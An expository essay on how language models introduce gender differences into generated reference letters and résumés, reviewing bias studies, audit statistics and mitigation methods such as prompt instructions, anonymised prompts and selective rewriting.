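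The models were told that every character was brilliant, so the experiment tested what they wrote about brilliant men and women, not which characters they would call brilliant. Shihadeh and colleagues do report that InstructGPT used the word "brilliant" more for men, with a score of 0.17 against −0.91 for women. Their method normally produces z-scores, and a z-score between about −2 and 2 is consistent with chance. If these are z-scores, the result for "brilliant" is too weak to count as evidence, while the result for "decided" (4.27 for men and 0.06 for women) is much stronger, though that word is closer to agency than to ability.

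A later test had models choose an explanation for someone's success. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave Aya Expanse 8B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama 3.3 70B short scenarios, such as a person winning a mathematics competition, with four possible reasons. They scored each answer as

*d* = (P(effort) + P(ability)) − (P(easy task) + P(luck))

This score can't detect the stereotype that credits men's success to talent and women's to effort. If a model gives ability 50% and effort 20% for a man, and the reverse for a woman, both get a score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Subtracting P(effort) from P(ability) would give 0.3 for the man and −0.3 for the woman. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that separating effort from ability could reveal further stereotypes.

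Even on the study's own score, the results did not consistently favor men. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more credit for effort and ability than men from the same groups. Llama 3.3 70B generally attributed success more to effort than to ability.

Tests of other kinds of wording give clearer results. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that several models wrote more communal and polite text with a female cue, and more agentic and direct text with a male one. In messages, the gap was larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) simulated how activation would spread from words about women or men through a network of a model's word associations. Stereotypical adjectives received more activation in all three models tested, but the effect was strongest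 in a network built from people's associations. Neither study isolates ability words, so there is less evidence that a man's name leads models to praise talent than that it leads them to use agentic language.

### Inferring the reverse of a concept's effect on gender

One possible mechanism is *semantic leakage*, in which any word in a prompt makes related words more probable, even when the word is irrelevant. For example, after "He likes yellow. He works as", a model may continue with "school bus driver". *Guilt by Association* (October 2026) tested whether semantic leakage produces gender stereotypes in nine models: the base and post-trained versions of four small open models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

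Each prompt described someone without stating a gender and then asked for the person's likely gender. In one version, the person used something with a gendered association, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In another, the person "walked past a cosmetics store". In the control, someone walked down the street. Female answers rose from 14.2% in the control to 34.8% when a female-associated concept was merely in the scene. Averaged over male and female concepts, passing by had 73% of the effect of taking part.

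Almost anyone can walk past a shop, so a model that was reasoning about the person should have treated these situations very differently. The result suggests that a word's mere presence can shift a model's output. The size of the shift is less certain because the control sentence was not a perfect match. In the four base models, even gender-neutral concepts slightly raised the probability of female pronouns.

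The experiment runs from a concept to a gender, while a reference letter runs from a gender to a description. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(word | man) ÷ P(word | woman) = [P(man | word) ÷ P(woman | word)] ÷ [P(man) ÷ P(woman)]

Suppose a model makes 60% of people men when the prompt describes them as "brilliant". If it makes 50% of people men when the prompt says nothing about brilliance, the right-hand side is 1.5 ÷ 1 = 1.5, and "brilliant" should be 1.5 times as common for men as for women. If it makes 70% of people men when the prompt says nothing about brilliance, the right-hand side is 1.5 ÷ 2.33 = 0.64, and "brilliant" should be more common for women. *Brilliance Bias in Generative AI* (Shihadeh, 2026) found that the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E mostly drew men when the prompt asked for someone "brilliant" or a "genius". This indicates that they associate brilliance with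 men only if they draw a smaller share of men when the prompt doesn't mention brilliance.

The rule also assumes that the model's association between a name and a description is about equally strong in both directions, which its training doesn't guarantee. The model makes separate predictions for the name after "a brilliant student called" and the adjective after "Joseph is a", and it learned them from different sentences. The inference also assumes that "brilliant" behaves like "cosmetics store", although the experiment's 124 concepts came from categories such as shops, sports and occupations, not from lists of praise.

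An auditor could test the reverse direction without either assumption. The prompt would ask for a letter about Alex without stating Alex's gender, and would mention that Alex shares an office with either Joseph or Kelly. If the mere presence of a man's name makes ability words more likely, Alex's letters should contain more of them when the colleague is Joseph.

### Prompts with few facts

A prompt with few facts could increase the gap simply by leaving more sentences for the model to invent. Suppose the facts in a prompt determine 10 of a letter's 15 sentences, and the model makes up the other five. Suppose also that the share of sentences that praise ability is 10 percentage points higher for men among the made-up sentences, and equal among the rest. The gap for the whole letter is then 10 × 5/15 ≈ 3.3 points. If the facts determine only three sentences, the gap grows to 10 × 12/15 = 8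 points.

The example assumes that made-up sentences are more biased, which Wan and colleagues did not establish. The agency gap was larger in LABE's letters than in letters based on biographies, but the two sets also differed in ways other than the amount of information in their prompts.

In a related study of hiring, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had models choose between pairs of résumés with a stated gender. The post-trained models favored women, but women's advantage in log-odds fell 29%, from 0.136 to 0.096, when a résumé had no work history. Models without post-training showed no such change.

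Wang and colleagues interpret this as a response to missing information, since removing the work history also removed the descriptions of the candidate's skills. But these candidates had no work experience, so the models may have been responding to inexperience instead. A clearer test would give a model one, three, six or ten facts from the same biography, request letters for a man and a woman each time, and measure how the gap between them changes.

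### Post-training as a rival explanation

The chain treats a model as a product of the text it first learned to predict, but post-training could weaken, reverse or add to what it learned from that text. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models each wrote 7,950 stories about people in 106 occupations. Between about 65% and more than 80% of the characters were women, well above their share in American employment data or in people's stereotypes about the same jobs. Simple copying would not produce this, but counting characters in finished models' stories can't identify what did.

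Wang and colleagues tested 29 models on 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices per model. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. To isolate the effect of post-training, the researchers compared ten models with and without it and found that it increased the advantage for women by 396%.

However, the influence of qualifications rose almost as much. The table shows each characteristic's effect on the log-odds that a model chose the candidate, calculated from the matched pairs.

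| Characteristic | Before post-training | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Having the relevant technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

Before post-training, the models chose almost at random. A model that starts to choose more consistently will show larger effects for everything it responds to, including gender. Dividing the effect of being a woman by the effect of a year of education removes most of this general increase. On that scale, being a woman was worth 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 years after. Post-training therefore increased the effect of gender on the outcome but hardly changed its size relative to the effect of education.

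The advantage also favors women, so it can't by itself explain why a model would credit men with more talent. If it carried over to letters, women should receive more praise. But choosing a candidate is a different task from describing one, and a model could choose a woman and still praise her for diligence rather than talent. In the safety portion of the post-training data for Olmo 3, one of the models, 5.8% of conversations mention gender, and some argue for women's equal standing. Examples like these might affect an explicit choice between a man and a woman more than the adjectives in a single letter, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

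Comparing the letters a model writes before and after post-training would test whether post-training affects how strongly it associates ability with men. An auditor could give both versions the same opening of a letter to continue. The auditor should report both the difference and the ratio between the rates of ability words for men and women, because post-training may change how much praise a model writes overall. If ability words rise from 8 to 12 per thousand for men and from 7 to 11 for women, the difference is still 1, but the ratio falls from 1.14 to 1.09.

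### What would establish the cause

The steps differ in the kind of evidence behind them, and an experiment on one outcome doesn't settle another.

| Step | Main evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| People credit men with talent | Tests of automatic associations | A measured stereotype, though people's stated views differ |
| The stereotype enters training text | Teaching reviews | A correlation on one website |
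| Models learn it from the text | Nadkarni and colleagues; Guilbeault and Desikan | Cause for pronouns and occupations; correlation for abstract words |
| A man's name brings out ability words | Matched prompts | Cause for agentic language; uncertain for ability words |
| Sparse prompts increase the gap | Letters from different prompts | A correlation with other possible explanations |
| Post-training changes the gap | Wang and colleagues | Cause for hiring choices; untested for wording |

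Researchers could test whether training text causes models to associate ability with men by applying the method of Nadkarni and colleagues to praise. They would find passages in the training text that call someone brilliant or gifted, swap the names and pronouns in enough of them to make such praise equally common for men and women, and retrain the model. A control model would be trained on text with the same number of swaps in passages that don't mention ability. Both models would write letters from matched prompts. If the gap in ability words shrank only in the first model's letters, the original passages were part of the cause.

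A small reduction in the gap would be hard to detect. Comparing the gaps of two models takes twice as many letters per gender from each model as measuring one gap, so detecting a fall of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 3,100 letters per gender from each model. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, since runs with the same setup produce different results.

The association might also remain after the swaps. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", from one batch of training text. The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer. They had presumably learned from earlier batches or from less direct connections. A model could likewise learn to associate men with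 talent from stories about male inventors that never use the word "brilliant".

Altering a trained model's internal activity would test a different step, from the model's representation of gender to its wording. Wang and colleagues changed a candidate's stated gender and recorded whether the model's internal activity shifted toward or away from choosing that candidate. They measured this activity without directly altering it, so their method can't show which part of it produces the choice. For letters, researchers could calculate the average difference in activity between prompts about men and prompts about women, then add that difference to the model's activity while it writes about someone whose gender is unstated. If the model then used more ability words, and a random change of the same size didn't have this effect, its internal representation of gender would be a cause of the wording.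 Finding out where that representation came from would still require retraining.

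## Judging whether the wording changes a candidate's chances

A wording difference affects a candidate only if the people or programs that read the text react to it. If the reaction is roughly proportional,

effect on the outcome = (wording difference) × (change in the outcome per unit of wording)

Most audits of generated text measure only the difference in wording. The harm also depends on how much readers care about the words in question, so a tiny difference can matter more than a large one in words that readers ignore.

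### Ratings and placements from human letters

In the second part of their 2009 study, Madera and colleagues removed names and pronouns from recommendation letters and asked faculty members to judge how hireable each applicant seemed. Letters with more communal language got lower ratings. Because the raters saw no names or pronouns, open prejudice against female applicants is an unlikely explanation.

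The result is still a correlation, because the letters differed in many other ways. A referee with little to say about an applicant's research may write about how pleasant the applicant is instead. The raters would then have been responding to the lack of detail about the research, and deleting the pleasant remarks wouldn't have helped the applicant. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to show some raters a letter with a sentence about the applicant's warmth and others the same letter without it.

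Eberhardt and colleagues searched personal websites, university placement records and LinkedIn for each economist's first job after applying, and ranked the universities that hired them. Among candidates who stayed in academia, women whose letters emphasized grindstone words tended to get jobs at less prestigious universities. The team found no such pattern for men. Men whose letters contained more standout words tended to get better academic placements, while the results for women varied.

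Economists usually send the same letters with every application, so one referee's choice of words reaches every employer. But referees know things that the data don't include. A referee may call a candidate hardworking because the research is careful but unoriginal, and a hiring committee can see that in the research itself. Referees also gave women fewer strong placement recommendations, such as recommending a candidate to any university, including the very best, but not more negative ones. If letters with many grindstone words, such as hardworking, also tend to end with a weaker recommendation, an analysis may wrongly attribute the recommendation's effect to the adjectives.

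The gap in grindstone words was only about 0.05 standard deviations. If, to take an invented example, each additional standard deviation of grindstone words moved a woman 20 places down the ranking of universities, this gap would move the average woman down one place. A woman whose letters were two standard deviations above average in grindstone words would move down 40.

Replacing communal words with agentic ones may not help women either. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that women whose cover letters sound less feminine are less likely to get jobs in male-dominated occupations. This fits the idea that people penalize women who don't behave as expected. The effect of a word can therefore depend on whether the reader knows the candidate's gender, so a study has to vary both.

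### Résumés that models write and then screen

A team at Bocconi University in Milan did this with language models. The models wrote résumés for imaginary job seekers and then scored them as an employer's screening software might. The team's paper, *Automating inequality?*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in November 2026.

In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass (2024) preregistered a design with three versions of the prompt, which describe the job seeker as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender. The version without gender helps show where a gap comes from. If its résumés resemble the men's, the model is changing its usual wording for women, and if they fall halfway between the men's and the women's, it is changing its wording for both.

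According to the Russian news report *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek 3.2 produced 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, or 60 per model for each occupation. The women's résumés put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, work that rarely leads to promotion.

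A leakage test on these résumés produced the 81% accuracy mentioned earlier, so the wording clearly differed by gender. The screening stage tests whether this difference put anyone at a disadvantage.

| Outcome | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Screening score, all occupations together | Almost no difference |
| Screening score, where women hold under 10% of jobs | About 2.7% lower |
| Screening score, where women hold over 80% of jobs | About 2.7% higher |
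| Chance of passing a simulated first screening, where women hold under 10% of jobs | 4.8 percentage points lower |
| Suggested pay, when the prompt stated the gender | 1.6% lower on average |

In an early summary of the project, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that models discriminated against women, especially when they both wrote and screened the applications, and that the effects were strongest in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. The published results still show a disadvantage for women in male-dominated occupations, but they don't support a general claim that the models score women lower.

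### Separating the wording from the stated gender

A woman's résumé can score lower because of its text or because the screening model is given her gender. Researchers can separate these causes by presenting a résumé that a model wrote for a woman as a man's, and one it wrote for a man as a woman's. The table shows invented average scores out of 100 for one occupation.

| | Presented as a man's | Presented as a woman's |
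|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Résumé written for a woman | 79.2 | 77.8 |

The full gap is 80.0 − 77.8 = 2.2 points. The difference down each column is the effect of the wording, because the stated gender stays the same. It is 0.8 points for candidates presented as men and 1.2 for those presented as women. The difference across each row is the effect of the stated gender, which is 1.0 or 1.4 points depending on the wording. The wording effects average 1.0 points and the gender effects average 1.2, which add up to the full 2.2.

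In this example, the same words reduce a woman's chances more than a man's. A study that scored only the résumés presented as men's would not detect this difference.

Antipov reports that in the Bocconi experiment, models could score an identical document differently when the stated gender changed, and that the wording the models had chosen also affected the scores. Neither Antipov's account nor Bot Mutiny's gives the size of each effect. The sizes determine how much an employer could reduce the gap by hiding a candidate's gender, since the wording would still affect the scores.

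Hiding the candidate's gender doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the screening model might infer gender from the words. Suppose it does so as accurately as the classifier did and lowers the score of anyone it classifies as a woman by 1 point. If errors are equally common for both genders, it will classify 81% of the women and 19% of the men as women. The women's average score will then be 0.62 points lower than the men's, even if the wording has no effect on how qualified they seem. Nobody has shown that the screening models infer gender in this way. Stating the gender explicitly, as in the table above, should make them less likely to do so.

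Women gained in female-dominated occupations but lost in male-dominated ones. If communal wording just made candidates look less capable, it should lower women's scores in both. The models may instead give higher scores to candidates who fit a stereotype of the occupation's workers. But helpfulness may also be a better qualification for nursing than for roofing, so the same words could legitimately count for more in nursing. The crossed comparison separates this explanation from a reaction to gender itself, because a résumé that emphasizes helpfulness should then gain as much in nursing when it is presented as a man's.

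### How opposite gaps cancel

Suppose a model scores equally qualified mechanics at 75 if they are men and 73 if they are women, and equally qualified nurses at 73 if they are men and 75 if they are women. Men and women both average 74 across the two occupations. An auditor who reports only the average will find no bias, although the model favors men as mechanics and women as nurses.

The choice of average matters as well. The figure of 74 gives each occupation equal weight, but few women apply to be mechanics. Suppose each job attracts 100 applicants, with 5 women among the mechanics and 85 among the nurses. Compared with an equally qualified applicant of the other gender, the average woman gains

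(85 × 2 − 5 × 2) ÷ 90 ≈ 1.8 points

and the average man gains

(95 × 2 − 15 × 2) ÷ 110 ≈ 1.5 points.

Both gain on average because most people in this example apply for jobs that their own gender dominates. The 5 female mechanics and the 15 male nurses lose. A pattern like this discourages people from entering occupations where their gender is in the minority, and an average across all women will not reveal it.

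Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, that this cancellation explains why earlier studies of hiring contradicted each other. A study of mostly female-dominated jobs would find an advantage for women, and one of mostly male-dominated jobs would find an advantage for men.

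The same reversal appears outside the United States. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a model score more than 14,000 artificial résumés based on the Mexican labor market, changing only the name and stated gender. Women applying for traditionally male jobs such as truck driver scored higher when presented as men, while men applying for nursing and primary teaching jobs scored higher when presented as women. Since the rest of each résumé stayed the same, these gaps come from the name and stated gender, not the wording.

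Averages can also hide disparities among real applicants, though this evidence concerns race rather than gender. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor's algorithms. Earlier work had pooled all of a vendor's data and found little sign of harm. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants were for positions where the screening disadvantaged them by the standards of American employment law.

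Carrasco Farré recommends auditing hiring models one occupation at a time, which requires a lot of data. The Bocconi experiment had 360 résumés per occupation across the six models, or 120 for each gender if the three versions of the prompt were equally common. According to the formula given earlier for reference letters, an audit with 120 independent texts per gender can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.36 standard deviations or more. Grouping occupations by their share of women, as in the results above, is a reasonable compromise, but an employer who wants to know about one job will need many more résumés for that job.

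### From a lower score to a missed interview

Screening often involves a cutoff, so a 2.7% gap in a score can change the outcome for everyone close to the cutoff. The gap might be negligible if employers used scores only as rough guidance.

In the mechanics example, the women's average of 73 is 2.7% below the men's average of 75. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 and that an employer interviews everyone who scores above 85. About 20.2% of the men and 15.9% of the women pass. With a stricter cutoff of 95, about 4.8% of the men and 3.3% of the women pass. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but women now pass at about 70% of the men's rate, compared with about 78% at the lower cutoff.

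This is why the 4.8-point gap in the Bocconi simulation is hard to judge without the pass rate. If 50% of men passed, 45.2% of women would, so about one in ten of the women who would have passed at the men's rate would not. If 10% of men passed, only 5.2% of women would, which is about half the men's rate. The gap also applies only to occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and so to a small share of female applicants.

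Large numbers of applications make the gap more systematic, though no bigger for any one person. A biased recruiter affects the applicants to one firm, but if many firms use the same model, a woman whose résumé it marks down may be marked down at each of them. Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants in their data were rejected by every employer they applied to more often than they would have been if employers had decided independently.

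Women's average screening score was almost the same as men's, but their average suggested pay was 1.6% lower. On a monthly salary of $5,000, that is about $79, or roughly $950 a year. Antipov adds that the gap could reach about $186 a month in occupations where the real pay gap is especially large. The average gap is smaller than all four gaps in Born and colleagues' negotiation experiment, the smallest of which was $1,594 for a salary target. Carrasco Farré notes that it is also far below the real pay gap between men and women. It could still widen the real gap if a woman takes the model's figure as an objective estimate and asks for less than she would otherwise.

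The suggested pay gap depends on the model and the prompt, including how the prompt conveys gender, so a single figure for "AI" is not meaningful. When the Bocconi team used a male or female name instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* compared requests from employees and employers, varying the pronouns in each. The pronoun made little or no apparent difference to the suggested salary for some combinations of ChatGPT model and prompt, and a substantial difference for others.

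### Models that favor women when the résumé stays the same

Several experiments have found that models favor women over equally qualified men. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. Women received higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, while Black men received lower ones. The researchers estimated that such differences could change a candidate's probability of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

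In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two candidates. Each model received a job description and two suitable résumés, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and then the same pair with the names swapped. A model whose choices depended only on the content would therefore choose the woman exactly half the time. All 22 models favored women, who won 56.9% of the choices overall. The share of pairs in which the woman won both times was thus about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which the man won both times.

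The forced choice probably makes the preference look stronger than it is. When Rozado asked the models to rate résumés one at a time, women scored only negligibly higher. When two résumés are similar, a slight preference can decide the choice, and so can an irrelevant factor such as their order. Most of the models tended to pick the first résumé in the prompt.

Other studies found similar results. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts, and models rated women and people of color above White men. Wang and colleagues found that post-training increased women's advantage when models chose between otherwise identical candidates.

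These results are compatible with the finding that models describe women less agentically. The experiments held the résumé fixed, so they measured the effect of the gender cue on a judge but not the effect of having a model write the résumé. Suppose a screening model adds 1 point for a woman's name, but the wording that a model gave her résumé lowers her score by 1.5 points. An experiment with fixed résumés would show a 1-point advantage for women, but a woman who used a model to write her résumé would score half a point lower than a man with the same career.

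A model's associations can also affect judging and writing in different ways. A model judging candidates produces one name or number, often with a man and a woman side by side in the prompt, and post-training may have taught it to be careful in exactly this situation. A model writing about a candidate chooses hundreds of words without comparing her with a man, and a slightly higher probability of "supportive" or a slightly lower probability of "led" is enough to change the overall impression of her.

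A single stereotype could produce both results. A model that associates women with being helpful and conscientious may describe them that way in its writing and also rate them higher for those qualities when it evaluates candidates. This is speculation, but an auditor could test it by checking whether the advantage for women is largest in jobs where those qualities matter most.

Studies disagree about how models treat identical résumés. In the Bocconi and Mexican experiments, candidates presented as women scored lower for male-dominated jobs. An and colleagues found a consistent preference for women across job positions, which cancellation between occupations cannot explain. The studies used different models, indicated gender differently and covered different jobs, and An's team looked only at entry-level candidates. Any of these differences could be responsible. Running the older fixed-résumé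 tests on the six newer models with the same 98 occupations would narrow down the cause.

### Testing the wording on real employers

The Bocconi results come from simulated screening of English résumés for American occupations. Antipov notes that they don't prove that real employers reject women at the same rate. The applicants were fictional, so nobody could correct a draft that left out an important project. A real applicant might, as Bot Mutiny advises, and the gap would then be smaller than in the experiment, at least for applicants who edit carefully.

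Human recruiters may also react differently from models. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which reviewers saw the same résumé under the name Emily or James and knew that the candidate had used AI. Reviewers of Emily's version were 22% more likely to question whether she could be trusted and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One reviewer said that James had "just needed a bit of help putting it together". The difference comes from the name, not the wording, which suggests that a woman who uses a model may face a penalty from human readers that would not appear in any analysis of her text.

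A field experiment could measure the effect of wording on employers directly. Researchers would take one career history, have a model write it up once for a man and once for a woman, and correct both versions so they contain the same facts. They would then send both versions to similar employers under the same woman's name and compare callback rates. Repeating this with a man's name would show whether agentic wording helps men more than women, as the evidence on cover letters suggests it might.

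Such an experiment would have to be large. If the callback rate is *p* on average and the wording changes it by δ, an 80% chance of detecting the change takes about

*n* = 15.7 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ δ²

applications with each version. A fall from 20% to 15.2%, the same 4.8 points as in the Bocconi simulation, would need about 990. But that gap combined the effects of wording and stated gender, and the wording alone may do much less. A fall from 20% to 19% would need about 24,600 applications with each version.

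## Reducing the difference and checking that it worked

People can try to reduce wording differences without waiting for a field experiment. A model-written letter that gives a woman less credit than her record supports is inaccurate, whether or not it affects whether she gets the job. Users can change the prompt or edit the draft, but changing the model's training is mostly up to developers.

### Telling the model to avoid bias

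The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Wan and Chang tested an instruction to "ensure that you display no biases in language agency across gender or race" on 96 randomly chosen prompts for each of LABE's three types of text.

The table averages Wan and Chang's results over the three types of text. A gender score of 0 means no difference between men and women. The overall score also covers race and combinations of race and gender. The last column shows the results of a rewriting method described below.

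| Model | Score | No remedy | Instruction | Selective rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Gender | 23.09 | 16.07 | 9.94 |
| ChatGPT | Overall | 47.28 | 35.50 | 24.07 |
| Mistral | Gender | 27.96 | 74.16 | 26.80 |
| Mistral | Overall | 36.00 | 64.85 | 37.60 |
| Llama 3 | Gender | 17.38 | 30.18 | 9.68 |
| Llama 3 | Overall | 45.90 | 43.01 | 41.89 |

Wan and Chang conclude that such instructions are unstable and often make bias worse. The gender scores fit that conclusion better than the overall scores do. Gender scores rose in six of the nine combinations of model and text type, while overall scores fell in five.

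Many of these changes could be chance. If a model has no bias at all, random variation between texts still produces an average gender score of

4σ² ÷ *n*

where σ is the standard deviation of the agentic share and *n* is the number of texts per gender. With 48 texts per gender and the 17-point standard deviation of the career essays, this comes to 24. Averaging several runs makes the score steadier but doesn't lower this figure if each run has its own score. Most of the gender scores in the table are about this size or smaller, and only Mistral's 74.16 is much larger.

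Whether the instruction seems to have helped Llama 3 also depends on the baseline. On LABE's full set of prompts, the average gender score without any instruction was 34.62 for ChatGPT, 51.99 for Mistral and 50.11 for Llama 3. Llama 3 seems to have improved relative to that average. Comparing the same 96 prompts is fairer, but the sample is too small to settle whether Llama 3 got better or worse.

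Because the score squares the difference, it also doesn't show whether the reviews of men or women were more agentic. After the instruction, 43.4% of the sentences in ChatGPT's reviews of women were agentic, compared with 40.8% in its reviews of men. Without the instruction, the percentage was 3.3 points higher for men across the full set of prompts. The instruction may therefore have reversed the gap in the reviews.

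In ChatGPT's letters, the gap between men and women shrank to 1.2 points because the agentic share fell more for men than for women. It was 53.1% for men and 52.0% for women, compared with 57.9% and 53.3% on the full set without the instruction. The gap also ran in opposite directions in different groups. Men's letters were 5.6 points more agentic among Asian applicants, while women's were 4.0 points more agentic among Hispanic applicants. Each of these groups had only about a dozen prompts, so their figures are unreliable.

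An instruction like this might fail because the model writes one letter at a time, with no letter for the other gender to compare it with, and a single letter doesn't show whether "supportive" is part of a pattern. The model can follow a more specific instruction, such as "describe results and leave out personality traits that are not in my notes", without that comparison, but Wan and Chang did not test one.

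### Asking for neutrality or favoring women in screening

The Bocconi team tested instructions on its simulated hiring process. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, according to Antipov and to Carlos Carrasco Farré's comments for SMC España. Asking them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, which was far too much. Carrasco Farré adds that, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias.

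Women's original disadvantage in male-dominated occupations was about 2.7%, so the correction was more than seven times as large. Antipov reports that the correction appeared regardless of occupation, so it also raised women's scores in jobs where they already had an advantage.

A cutoff would magnify the overcorrection. In the earlier mechanics example, women averaged 73 and men 75, with a standard deviation of 12. If the instruction raised the women's average by 20%, to 87.6, about 59% of the women would pass a cutoff of 85, compared with 20% of the men.

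Assigning the model a personality is another kind of instruction. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements to test whether open models would recommend a man or an equally qualified woman for an interview. Models given less agreeable personas made less stereotyped recommendations. That result is about which candidate the models chose. Using such personas to reduce bias in wording would need separate testing, partly because a less agreeable persona might also write a less generous letter.

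### Giving the model more facts

A detailed prompt leaves less for the model to invent. A professor requesting a letter for Kelly can list her projects, what she did in each and how they turned out, instead of describing her only as "a 22-year-old student".

The Bocconi experiment provides some support for this. Antipov reports that detailed information about education and experience reduced the differences in content between men's and women's résumés, but he doesn't say by how much. The models' scoring of the résumés remained biased, so an applicant who supplies more detail may get a fairer résumé but still face a biased screening model.

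Giving the model more facts doesn't remove the difference entirely, since Wan and colleagues still found an agency gap in letters based on biographies. A model can give the same fact a different emphasis, for example by writing that a man "led" a project and a woman "contributed to" it.

The facts a user gives the model can also reflect the user's bias. A professor who remembers that a woman was helpful in the lab but forgets that she designed the experiment will leave the design work out of the prompt. Matched prompts can't detect the problem, because both versions contain the same incomplete notes. Answering the same questions about every student (what they were responsible for, what decisions they made, what changed as a result) would make such omissions less likely.

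### Leaving gender out and adding it afterwards

The user can also hide the gender cue from the model by writing "the applicant" or a placeholder in the prompt, then adding the name and pronouns to the finished letter.

If the rest of the prompt contains no gender cue, a man and a woman with the same record have the same prompt. Their letters then come from the same probability distribution, so the expected difference D(x) is zero whatever associations the model has learned. Unlike deleting predictive words from a finished résumé, this method doesn't remove any job-relevant content.

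Removing gender cues from a prompt is less effective if some remain. A women's college, a maternity leave or the captaincy of a women's team reveals gender, and the user's earlier conversations might too if the chatbot can consult them. A user could replace "women's rugby captain" with "rugby captain" in the prompt and restore the original phrase afterwards.

The model may also supply a gender itself. If the draft uses "he" throughout, the model may have written it as if the person were a man. Men and women would still get equal treatment, since this would happen for both, but the user has to correct every pronoun. Asking for a draft without pronouns makes the corrections easier. Replacing pronouns automatically is error-prone in English because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", and changing "they" to "she" can require changing the verb. Languages such as German need changes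 to nouns as well.

If the name is added after the letter is written, it still gives the next reader a cue to the person's gender. Neutral wording doesn't prevent a screening model or a recruiter from treating women differently.

### Rewriting sentences after the draft

*Controllable Debiasing* describes PowerTransformer, a 2020 program that rewrites sentences to change how they portray people, using the power and agency that verbs imply. But changing a verb can also change the facts. In an invented example, "she searched for a new job" implies more agency than "she waited for a new job", but it describes a different event.

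Wan and Chang propose a newer method, Mitigation via Selective Rewrite. Their classifier labels each sentence in a draft as agentic or communal. The model then receives the draft and the labels, picks out communal phrases and suggests more agentic replacements. The other sentences stay as they are.

The method lowered the gender score in six of nine cases. The overall score was lowest with the method in five cases, with the instruction in two, and in the original text in the other two. The method's averages look better than the instruction's, but they come from the same small samples.

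The example in the rewriting prompt shows how the method can go wrong. The original text describes Jenny, a lawyer, as "always warm and helpful to all her coworkers". The suggested replacement credits her with constructive contributions and "great leadership in her team". The original doesn't mention leadership, so the example teaches the model to invent it.

Carmen's review has the same problem. The rewrite adds that she uses "effective teaching strategies" and has a "strategic perspective", neither of which appeared in the original. Four of the nine sentences changed, but the number labeled agentic rose only from four to five. The rewrite also kept the phrase "As a Hispanic female professor", although a student review doesn't need to mention her gender or ethnicity.

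Rewriting can also create new differences by race. The table shows the percentage of agentic sentences in Mistral's reviews of professors.

| Group | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 47.9 | 44.4 | 64.7 | 61.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Black | 42.0 | 38.0 | 68.7 | 51.3 | 4.0 | 17.3 |
| Hispanic | 40.4 | 35.6 | 54.7 | 59.7 | 4.8 | −5.0 |
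| Asian | 44.1 | 40.1 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Every group's reviews became 13 to 27 points more agentic. The average gap between men and women barely changed, from 4.1 to 4.0 points, but among Black professors it more than quadrupled, to 17 points. The size of that increased gap is uncertain because, with only 12 reviews of Black men and 12 of Black women, its 95% interval would run from about 4 to 31 points. The "before" figures come from the full set of prompts. On the 96 sampled prompts, the original gender score for these reviews was 0.05, and compared with that baseline, the rewriting made the gender gap much worse.

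This outcome is less surprising because the method makes communal sentences more agentic for everybody, without comparing men with women. It can close a gap only if women's texts have more communal sentences to rewrite and the rewriting works equally well for both groups.

The same classifier chooses which sentences to rewrite and scores the result. A rewrite that only adds words the classifier treats as agentic will improve the score without improving the review. An auditor should therefore score the rewritten text with a different classifier or ask people to rate it without telling them which version they are reading.

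Removing all communal language may be a mistake. A nurse's kindness to patients may be real and relevant, and replacing it with praise for her leadership would make her letter less accurate and possibly less useful. Some readers also penalize women whose applications sound less feminine. It is safer to delete claims that the facts don't support than to delete communal ones.

### Changing the model's training

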